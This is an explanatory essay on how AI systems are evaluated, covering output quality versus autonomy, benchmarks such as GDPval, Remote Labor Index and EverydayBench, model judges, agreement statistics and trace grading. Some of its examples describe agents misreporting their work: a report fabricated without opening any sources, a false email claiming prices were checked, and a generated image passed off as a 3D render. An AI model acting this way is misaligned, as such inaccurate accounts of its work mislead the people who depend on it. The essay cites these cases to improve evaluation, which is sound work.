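# Judging AI Systems by the Quality of Their Output or by What They Do on Their Own

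## Two things an evaluation can judge

To evaluate an artificial intelligence (AI) system, evaluators give it tasks and score the results. They can judge output quality, which is how good the finished work is by the standards of the people who would use it, or autonomous action, which is whether the system can choose and take all the steps from instruction to result without human help. The distinction has become important because AI systems used to only answer questions, and companies now sell ones that browse the web, write and run software, and work alone for long stretches.

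Suppose a retailer's manager wants a report comparing the firm's prices with those of five competitors. The job involves finding the competitors' price lists, matching equivalent products, recording the prices and writing up the differences. An AI system attempts it four times. In the first attempt, an analyst steers every step, naming the sites to open and correcting the product matches, and the report is good. In the second, the system works alone and the report is just as good. In the third, it works alone and saves a finished document in the right folder, but the document compares single bottles with cases of twelve and leaves out two competitors. In the fourth, it writes a convincing report, with neat tables and links, without opening any competitor's price list.

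| Version of the report | Output quality | Autonomous action | Usefulness to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with a person steering each step | Pass | Fail | Depends on how long the steering took |
| Good, made unaided | Pass | Pass | Likely, if the manager needed a report |
| Finished unaided, but unusable | Fail | Pass, if finishing is enough | None |
| Convincing, sources never opened | Pass on a quick reading, fail once someone checks the prices | Fail, since the system skipped most of the task | Probably harmful, if the manager acts on it |

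The unusable report shows that the idea of autonomy is ambiguous. The system passes if "carrying a task to a result" only means delivering a complete document, but fails if the document has to be one the manager would accept. Many tests use the stricter reading, so the result of what looks like a test of autonomy also depends on quality.

### Quality, autonomy and usefulness

Quality is a property of the output, so two identical reports deserve the same grade even if one took up an analyst's whole afternoon and the other needed no human time. The grade does depend on who will use the report and for what. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a market scan, a check on a company before an acquisition and a scientific report each call for a different standard of completeness and sourcing. For research reports, the company suggests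 checking whether the retrieved sources support the claims, whether the key facts are present and whether the sources are authoritative. The report with the unopened price lists would fail the first check because the system retrieved nothing.

Autonomy belongs to the process: who decides and who acts between the request and the result. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. They imagine one system with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and a single request, for help in understanding generative AI's effect on the American economy, and describe five ways of handling it:

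- The user is an operator, who plans the work while the system suggests search queries or completes lines of code.
- The user is a collaborator, who divides a shared plan with the system and can take over its part at any time.
- The user is a consultant, who comments on the system's plan and findings but cannot edit them directly.
- The user is an approver, who supplies a password or confirms the format of the report.
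- The user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model is equally capable in all five. A strong system can therefore have little autonomy if its developers make it get approval before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple enough.

People may therefore allow a system much less autonomy than it could manage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how long the company's programming tool, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, and the growth was smooth across releases of new models. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each release if capability alone had driven the change, so it concluded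 that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Duration is a rough proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes sooner, and the figures cover a single product. But they show why records of use and tests of what a system can do alone cannot replace each other.

Usefulness is the difference a system makes to what people achieve, compared with not having it. It is separate from both the work and the process, and nobody can judge it from the finished report alone. Suppose the analyst could have written the price comparison in four hours without the AI system. If steering the system took one hour, it saved the analyst three hours, but if steering took five, the analyst spent an extra hour on an equally good report. Even a flawless report that the system produced without help isn't useful if the manager never needed it.

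An evaluation's result also depends on what the AI system is compared with. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Researchers call this difference uplift, and it can be measured for benefits too. An analyst who already subscribes to a price-tracking service gains less from an AI system than one who has only a web browser.

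### What exactly is on trial

These distinctions matter most for agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the word, even among leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which includes autonomy in the definition. Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. In its study of Claude Code and other uses of its models, Anthropic used a simpler test, counting a system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. Under a similar definition, an agent is an AI model set up to take actions with tools over many steps. This definition doesn't specify how much the agent does alone, which is helpful because evaluators can then measure it.

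The harness, which some writers call a "scaffold", is the software that sets a model up with tools, memory and instructions. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a restrictive harness can artificially limit a capable model. If the harness in the pricing example had no web browser, the model could not have opened a price list, however well it planned. Short of declining the job, the best it could have done was write a convincing report with no real sources.

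Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools and repeated attempts so that a test shows what a model can do. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, advised testers to give a model the best tools and scaffolding available, including at a minimum the chance to reason step by step and use a command line. It described this advice as informed guesswork. Britain's AI Security Institute reports research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But a score that experts obtained after weeks of tuning may be a poor predictor of what an ordinary user will get from the same model.

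All of these choices involve the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and have to infer them from test scores. AI researchers face the same difficulty because they rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-generating models that most agents run on. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

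That finding is about what benchmark designers wrote down, and a benchmark might be valid even if nobody argued for it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked at the scores themselves, comparing how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same concept should rank the models in roughly the same order, and that tests of different concepts should agree less. Often the rankings did not follow this pattern. Rankings on one part of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests, so that part may mostly measure reasoning. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as the way answers are scored, agreed more than benchmarks that shared a subject. Labeling a benchmark "reasoning" or "autonomy" is therefore a claim that needs support.

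### From conversation to completed tasks

Early proposals for judging machines did not require them to take actions. In the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, a person exchanges text with an unseen partner and tries to tell from the conversation alone whether the partner is a human or a machine. A machine could pass without being able to carry out a task such as looking up a price.

Later benchmarks for language models replaced the conversation with questions and the human judge with an answer key. El Filali and Bedar trace their development from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, through its harder successor, to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. These benchmarks scored answers to self-contained questions. They hardly tested autonomy, because the model had no steps to choose. They also soon became too easy, and the strongest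 models have effectively solved MMLU.

Agent benchmarks measure whether an agent completes a task. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real bug report from a public software project and has to change the code so that failing tests pass and passing tests keep passing. According to Anthropic, scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. WebArena gives agents tasks in a web browser, and OSWorld gives them tasks that can involve the whole computer. In both, a program checks the state of the system afterwards, so an agent asked to place an order gets credit only if the order exists.

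### Rating performance and autonomy separately

As this change was getting under way, a group at Google DeepMind proposed a vocabulary that kept the criteria apart. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, were trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They rated systems on performance, by comparison with people who have the relevant skill. Above a baseline with no AI come five levels:

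- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

"Levels of AGI" also recorded whether a system reached its level on a narrow task or across a wide range of tasks. It classed a program that predicts protein shapes better than any scientist as superhuman and narrow. In 2023, it rated ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

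Autonomy has its own scale, with six levels. At the lowest, a human does everything. At the next five, AI serves as a tool for small sub-tasks, a consultant that a person calls on, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a person guides it, and a fully autonomous agent. This use of "agent" is much narrower than the usual one. Morris and colleagues describe the scales as correlated. Better performance "unlocks" higher autonomy, but people don't have to use it. They observe that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner may still need one that can't.

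Under this scheme, the steered price report and the unaided one could earn the same performance rating and differ only in autonomy. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which combines autonomy, performance and economic value. A system that met only two of these three conditions would not count as AGI.

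The scheme has no separate scale for usefulness, partly by design. The group wanted to rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone used it, because legal and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. They recognised that a system's capability and its usefulness can differ. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at the expert level for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only competent in practice, because most people found it too hard to write prompts that produced its best pictures.

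The scheme gave people a clear way to talk about the two criteria, but it did not include a test. It left open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, rates the scheme highly for making the role of autonomy explicit but finds the link between human percentiles and levels underspecified. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the scheme with a list of the human mental abilities a general system should match, but says that existing benchmarks still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

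### Why most agent benchmarks mix the criteria

In a typical agent benchmark, evaluators start the agent, leave it alone and grade its output. A pass means that the output met the grader's standard and that the agent needed no help. A fail is much harder to interpret. The system that produced the steered price report might score zero, because nobody would be there to steer it. A system that confuses bottles with cases might get the same score, as might one that stops at a login page because it has no password. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy nonetheless rely on benchmarks of capability.

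This can mislead people who care about risk as much as people who want help with their work. Feng and colleagues describe two agents trying to earn money. One succeeds alone, while the other fails alone but would succeed if a user clicked once to approve an action. A pass-or-fail test rates them very differently, although in practice the danger is similar.

Feng and colleagues' remedy is an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, it tries again with a standby user who may only give approvals, then with one who may also give advice, and so on until it reaches the target. The evaluation thus holds quality fixed and measures the least human involvement the agent needs to reach it. The procedure can take five rounds per agent, and the standby user's skill would also need to be fixed, since an expert would presumably help the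 agent succeed more often than a novice would. They offer the procedure as a sketch and report no results. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a method that leaves out the output altogether and scores the code used to run an agent, without giving the agent a task. This isolates autonomy but doesn't show whether the agent does anything well.

Even a benchmark that separated the two perfectly would not show whether a system is useful. In one test Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole that got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen, and the grader marked the run as a failure. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, suggests that benchmark designers ask whether a system that solved their benchmark would make a person more productive. El Filali and Bedar, who report this suggestion,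 think SWE-bench meets that standard because programmers fix bugs every day. The question is a sensible way to choose tasks, but the answer remains a prediction until someone compares the productivity of people with and without the system.

Researchers judge quality mainly by having people or AI models grade finished work against written criteria. They judge autonomy from records of what agents did, programs that inspect the results, and estimates of how long a task an agent can finish alone. To assess usefulness, they compare test results with the verdicts of the people who would use the work, run trials in which only some participants have AI, and study surveys and work records.

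## Grading the finished work

Suppose the retailer's manager has two unsigned price reports, one by an analyst and one by an AI system. The manager can read both and pick the better one, or score each against a rubric, which is a list written in advance of what a good report must contain. Both methods take a skilled person a long time, so evaluators often give the job to another AI model, known as a model judge. All of these methods grade output quality, but they can produce very different verdicts on the same system.

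### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses blind comparisons. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's gross domestic product. OpenAI chose occupations that pay large total wages and consist mostly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

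A comparison has four steps:

1. The AI system receives the request and the files and produces the finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.
2. An expert in the same occupation reads the request, then looks at the system's work and the professional's work without labels.
3. The expert ranks them and explains the choice in writing. This takes more than an hour on average.
4. Other experts repeat the exercise. For the published results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

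Researchers then have to turn wins, ties and losses into a score. A system that wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45 scores 40% if only wins count, 47.5% if a tie is worth half a win, and 55% if a tie counts as a success. GDPval's headline figure counts ties as successes. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. Newer models have since replaced all seven that OpenAI tested.

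A piece of work can lose to an experienced professional's and still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of the ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they preferred it to the professional's after all.

To rank many systems against each other, evaluators often convert the results of comparisons into Elo ratings, a method that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the odds that one system's work will beat the other's:

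odds of winning = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win about 91% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76%. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. The ratings only compare systems with each other, so the highest-rated one may still produce work that nobody would accept.

### How style and length sway the graders

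Patwardhan and colleagues warn that even with the names removed, their experts may have guessed which model they were reading from its style, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Appearance also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions and calculating correctly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its layouts, avoid odd characters and cut excess words raised its win rate by five percentage points.

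Some reward for style is fair, since a client who orders slides cares what they look like. It becomes a problem when graders can see the style more easily than the substance, as in public voting. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Few voters check the facts, and voters tend to favour longer answers and ones with headings, lists and bold type. In 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting shift the odds of a vote and removes that effect from the rankings. The correction can remove too much, since some answers are longer because they cover more.

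### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures whether work would be accepted rather than which work is better. The 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are mostly past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

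An AI agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, it must also satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work does. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, far less than GDPval's experts did, partly because one serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

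In the original results, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, although its win rate on GDPval at about the same time was 39%. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. GDPval's requests include the full context and are mostly for documents, whereas the freelance projects are longer and often need video, audio or 3D models. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, corrupted files in 17.6%, and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, including some videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

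The agents failed nearly every project, so the automation rate hardly distinguished them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' results with each other and calculated Elo ratings, with the human professionals' rating fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, which implies odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of Manus in a direct comparison.

In June 2026, the trade press described the index as a new benchmark from Scale AI. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, reported a best score of 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6, and noted that it had barely moved since the launch. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, told Dunham that agents did better on logos, where a polished look can sway evaluators. An attractive window design, by contrast, is useless to a client if its dimensions are wrong.

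The scores soon rose sharply. Later in 2026, the Center for AI Safety's update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The organisation's newsletter, *AISN #76*, puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic published a figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

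Better models probably account for most of the rise, but the harness improved too. For the mid-2026 update, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5.

### Scoring against a rubric

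Mazeika and colleagues first wrote a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall judgment. Similarly, software maintainers sometimes reject code that passes every automatic test. But an overall judgment is hard to repeat and doesn't identify what went wrong, and a good rubric can help with both problems.

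*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 tasks of the kind people might hand to an assistant, such as planning a trip or finding a bag under $75 for a day's backpacking. An answer key would not work for the bag task, because several bags could be right and a price change could make any of them wrong by next week. The researchers instead fixed the criteria in advance and let each agent choose its own answer. Each task has 7.6 criteria on average, and at least three people agreed on them. The criteria include unstated needs that the user would expect an assistant to notice, such as advice about cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

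One task asks the agent to recommend between one and three studio apartments. The evaluation works like this:

1. A program recalculates the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in, and compares them with the user's limits.
2. An AI model opens the listing pages that the agent cited and checks whether they support the rent and the availability date. If a page won't load, the claim counts as unverified and not as false.
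3. A model judge receives the agent's work and the results of these checks. It scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5.
4. The program takes a weighted average of the scores. The task passes if the average is at least 85% of the maximum and no part scores below 3.

The minimum for each part stops excellent work in one place from hiding a serious gap in another. Two versions of the retailer's price report, with invented weights and scores, show how the rule works:

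| Part of the report | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of matched prices | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Sources for the prices | 30% | 4 | 5 |
| Summary for the manager | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 4.3 out of 5 (86%) | 4.4 out of 5 (88%) |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Report B has the higher average but fails because of its summary. Such cases were rare. When Huang and colleagues removed the minimum, only five more of the 1,463 runs passed.

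Huang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model, harness and settings, and 32.30% of all runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 54.55% of tasks. The harness made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 12.99% in Qwen Code.

These percentages depend heavily on the passing threshold the researchers chose. Opus 5.5 would have passed 85.71% of the tasks at a threshold of 75%, and 11.69% at 95%. The ranking of the systems changed much less. EverydayBench is therefore better evidence for how the systems rank than for the claim that the best ones can handle about half of everyday tasks.

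An average rubric score gives credit for unfinished work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A model could get that score by completing 65% of the tasks perfectly and earning nothing on the rest, or by doing about two-thirds of every task and finishing none. On EverydayBench, one system ranked seventeenth by average score but eighth by the number of tasks it passed.

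Because the checks use live web pages, the same work can also get a lower grade later. When Huang and colleagues regraded a set of results, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, as prices and availability changed. The drop is intentional, because a recommendation with last month's prices is less useful to a shopper. A fair comparison between two systems therefore requires grading them at about the same time.

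The scores for separate parts show what kind of mistake each system makes. Cheaper systems were more likely to omit required items or deliver a file in the wrong format. The strongest ones most often lost a point because they claimed more than a source supported. For instance, Opus 5.5 suggested that a bookstore reward customers for referrals with anything from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the mention, an error that a quick reader would probably miss.

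### Using a model as the judge

A model judge can read thousands of reports for much less than an expert's time would cost. In the simplest version, the judge receives the request and the finished work and gives a score. A rubric divides that judgment into smaller questions. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent produces several office files and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. One such judge, Archipelago, compares the files before and after the agent's run and extracts the text of whatever changed, without ever opening the finished files the way a client would. It makes a separate call to a language model for each criterion.

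Before relying on an automatic grader, evaluators measure how often it agrees with people. GDPval's grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders choosing at random between two reports would agree about half the time, so both figures show less agreement than they seem to. The grader also agreed less with the experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. It runs on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

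Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model judge and the manager each pass about 72% of a pile of price reports. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both pass a report about 52% of the time and both fail it about 8% of the time, so they would agree about 60% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 85% of the reports, kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which means they achieve 62.5% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

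Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything gets the same grade. In the original Remote Labor Index, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about whether an agent's work was acceptable, but almost all of it was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. The evaluators were surely not guessing, since they had to justify their verdicts in writing, but the raw percentage is weak evidence of their reliability. When they compared two agents' results, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. Chance agreement was about 33%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. In most of these disagreements, one evaluator saw a tie, and direct contradictions made up only 5.9%.

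Huang and colleagues used a version of kappa that treats a near miss, such as a 4 against a 5, as partial agreement. They had two people repeat part of the judge's work:

| What they graded | Judge and humans | Human and human |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the finished work, from 1 to 5 | 0.628 | 0.642 |
| Whether a cited page supports a claim | 0.709 | 0.810 |

The model judge agreed with people on rubric scores almost as well as people agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, because two careful people using the same written descriptions often gave different scores. People agreed more when checking sources, but there the judge did noticeably worse than a second person would have. Both tests were small, with 72 parts of finished work for the rubric and 90 claim-and-page pairs for the sources.

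A judge can be tested on whether it catches planted errors, as well as on how often it agrees with people. Huang and colleagues also planted 472 errors in agents' work, such as a changed price or a citation to the wrong page. Their full procedure caught 90.7% of them, while a judge that only gave the work an overall score caught 80.7%. The full procedure's scores also varied less when it graded the same work again, but it raised false alarms on 11.7% of the claims that the researchers had left alone.

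A judge that works well on current AI systems may fail on later ones. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older systems, as human evaluators had. The judge then graded two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where humans accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans accepted 8.33%. It still put the models in nearly the right order.

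The center explains that a proper inspection requires opening each file in professional software and using that software well, which is still difficult for agents. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images of it. It delivered a crude model and a good-looking image made with an image generator. A judge that looks only at the image will approve it. As agents get better at producing work that looks right, more of the remaining errors will probably be of this kind. A model judge therefore seems safer for ranking systems than for deciding how much of their work a client would accept, and evaluators need to check its judgments against those of people again whenever a new model appears.

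### Getting it right every time

EverydayBench counts one completed run per task, so a pass does not show that the system would pass again. A manager who orders a new price report every Monday needs to know how often the system gets it right.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools, and a model judge compared their answers with the correct ones.

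The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer correctly 16 times in a row, four times on each of the four variants. On this measure of consistency, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models became large ones. Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on consistency.

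If errors were random, the drop would be even steeper. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and a system with that success rate would get all 16 independent tries right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Running a system again and comparing the answers can expose an occasional error, but not one that the system makes every time, because the answers will agree.

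Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates are likely to be higher than they would be for a random selection of easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved misreading an image. The test provides little evidence about performance on long tasks with tools, which are what most agents do.

### What the finished work leaves out

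Even a perfect grader can't always tell from the output who or what did the work. GDPval's experts see what a model produced but not the steps that produced it. The fake bathroom image is an extreme case, but ordinary omissions can be just as invisible. In one EverydayBench task, a user wanted wage figures for software developers. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the official category also included testers but left this out of its report. Huang and colleagues had to search the model's trace, the record of its steps, to learn that it had found this. Other evaluators use programs that inspect the files or applications after a run.

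A grade also doesn't measure whether anyone benefited from the work. In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took an average of 404 minutes. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to review each result. The researchers calculated that experts would spend about 360 minutes per task if they reviewed the model's work once and did the whole task themselves whenever it fell short, which would happen 61% of the time. Experts would then work only 1.12 times as fast as they did without AI. With the weaker GPT-4o, they would take longer than without AI.

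The calculation probably understates the model's usefulness, since an expert could often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it also overstates it by leaving out the damage a catastrophic mistake could do. Nor is it based on observed use, because the experts timed their own tasks and graded the model's work but never used its output to get a job done.

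## Checking what an agent did without help

To score autonomous action, evaluators need a rule for how much an agent must do alone. They also need evidence of what the agent did, which the finished work seldom provides.

### Turning autonomy into a rule

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of AI products, includes only agents that can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, starting from a general request without step-by-step instructions. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a web page or saving a file.

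This rule covers only what the index calls "goal complexity". To meet the separate autonomy requirement, a product must reach at least the collaborator level on the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Products must also be able to change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no experiments, so a product's place in the index is evidence of what its developers designed it to do, not of how often it succeeds.

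Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, scored individual runs instead. They took job tasks from O\*NET, a database of American occupations, and had an AI model turn them into office requests with key facts missing. In one, a recruiter wants to fill a "senior opening" but leaves out the job title, the interview time and the name of the hiring manager. An agent attempts the job while a simulated user answers its questions. A model judge then rates its autonomy from 1 to 5:

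- 1: The agent did not finish, even if the user steered it heavily.
- 2: It completed little without substantial redirection.
- 3: It completed some or most of the work, but the user had to step in several times.
- 4: It finished with limited steering.
- 5: It finished alone, apart from asking for facts that only the user could supply.

Applied to the retailer's price report, the two measures can disagree:

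| What the agent does | Three-call rule | Autonomy rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Opens every competitor's site and finishes alone, but compares bottles with cases | Met | Probably 5 |
| Asks which five competitors to use, then finishes alone | Met | 5 |
| Guesses the competitors and finishes alone | Met | Up to 5 |
| Runs one program that collects the prices and writes the report | Not met, with a single call | 5 |
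| Finishes after the manager corrects its product matches several times | Met, if it makes three calls between corrections | 3 |

The three-call rule counts actions whether or not they achieved anything. It is a reasonable way to separate agents from chatbots, but most current agents would probably pass, so it can't rank them. The rubric measures help in finer steps, but it combines help and completion in a single score. An agent could score 1 because it worked alone and ran out of turns, or because it failed despite constant steering.

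The rubric also lets an agent score well by guessing a missing fact. Somerstep and colleagues therefore rate the agent's questions separately, and guessing earns a 1 on that scale. In about 3,200 runs, the agent most often asked for only some of the missing facts, yet it often completed the workflow anyway. The researchers suggest it could infer enough on its own. But the same model, Kimi K2.5, played the agent, the user and the tools. A simulated calendar might accept an interview date that a real hiring manager would reject.

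### Checking the result and the record

An end-state check is a program that inspects the files, database or application after a run to see whether the agent completed the task. It does not use the agent's own account, which may be wrong. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives the examples of a booking summary for a ticket the agent never bought and a refund it submitted twice.

Suppose the retailer's manager asks an agent to cut the online shop's prices for ten wines to match the cheapest competitor, change nothing else, and email a list of the changes. Afterwards, a program compares the shop's database with a copy from before the run and checks the outbox. The agent passes because the ten prices are right, the others are unchanged, and the email is there.

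The agent's trace shows that two competitors' pages didn't load, so it took those prices from last month's spreadsheet, which happened to still be correct. Its first command changed every price in the shop, and the agent took four minutes to notice and restore them. In the email, it falsely claimed that it had checked all ten prices that day.

| What the manager asked for | End-state check | Trace grading |
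|---|---|---|
| Match the cheapest competitor on ten wines | Pass: all ten prices are correct | Partial: two came from an old spreadsheet |
| Change nothing else | Pass: the other prices are the same as before | Fail: every price was wrong for four minutes |
| Email a list of the changes | Pass: the email lists ten changes | Fail: the agent made a false claim about its checks |

The manager has good reason to care about the trace, because a customer could have ordered at the wrong price during those four minutes, and the old spreadsheet may be out of date next time. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports both kinds of score for the same run. One grader compares the agent's files with a reference solution and inspects the logs, and another scores each turn of the trace against a rubric.

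Trace grading can be too strict if it penalises an agent for taking an unexpected but good route. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests everyday online tasks, gives its model judge a recording of a person doing the same task, along with the agent's screenshots, messages, browser actions and network traffic. The judge uses the person's recording to establish the correct final state, so an agent that reaches an equivalent state by another route still passes.

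Writing a good trace grader is hard. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) collected traces, some with more than 350 events, from 20 agents and asked AI coding assistants to write programs to evaluate them. Without special guidance, the assistants often planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords. The standard approach produced a working, meaningful evaluation on the first run in 17.5% of cases. A system with built-in evaluation instructions and templates raised that to 65%, so a person would still have to fix or replace about a third of the graders.

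### Combining three kinds of evidence

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, combines traces with two other records. The trace contains the agent's actions, server logs record the requests that reached each service, and a snapshot preserves the environment after the run. If an agent writes that it has sent an invoice, the trace shows whether it used the email tool, the log shows whether the email service received the request, and the snapshot shows whether the invoice exists. The agent cannot access the answers or rubrics until it has finished.

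Programs check clear-cut requirements, such as the contents of a file, and a model judge handles open-ended ones, such as the quality of the writing. The results go into a formula:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), where α + β = 1

Completion is the weighted share of the task's criteria that the agent met. Robustness measures recovery from technical faults. If two kinds of tool fail during a run and the agent later gets one of them to work, its robustness is 0.5. Safety multiplies the rest of the score, so breaking a rule such as "change nothing else" reduces the total to zero.

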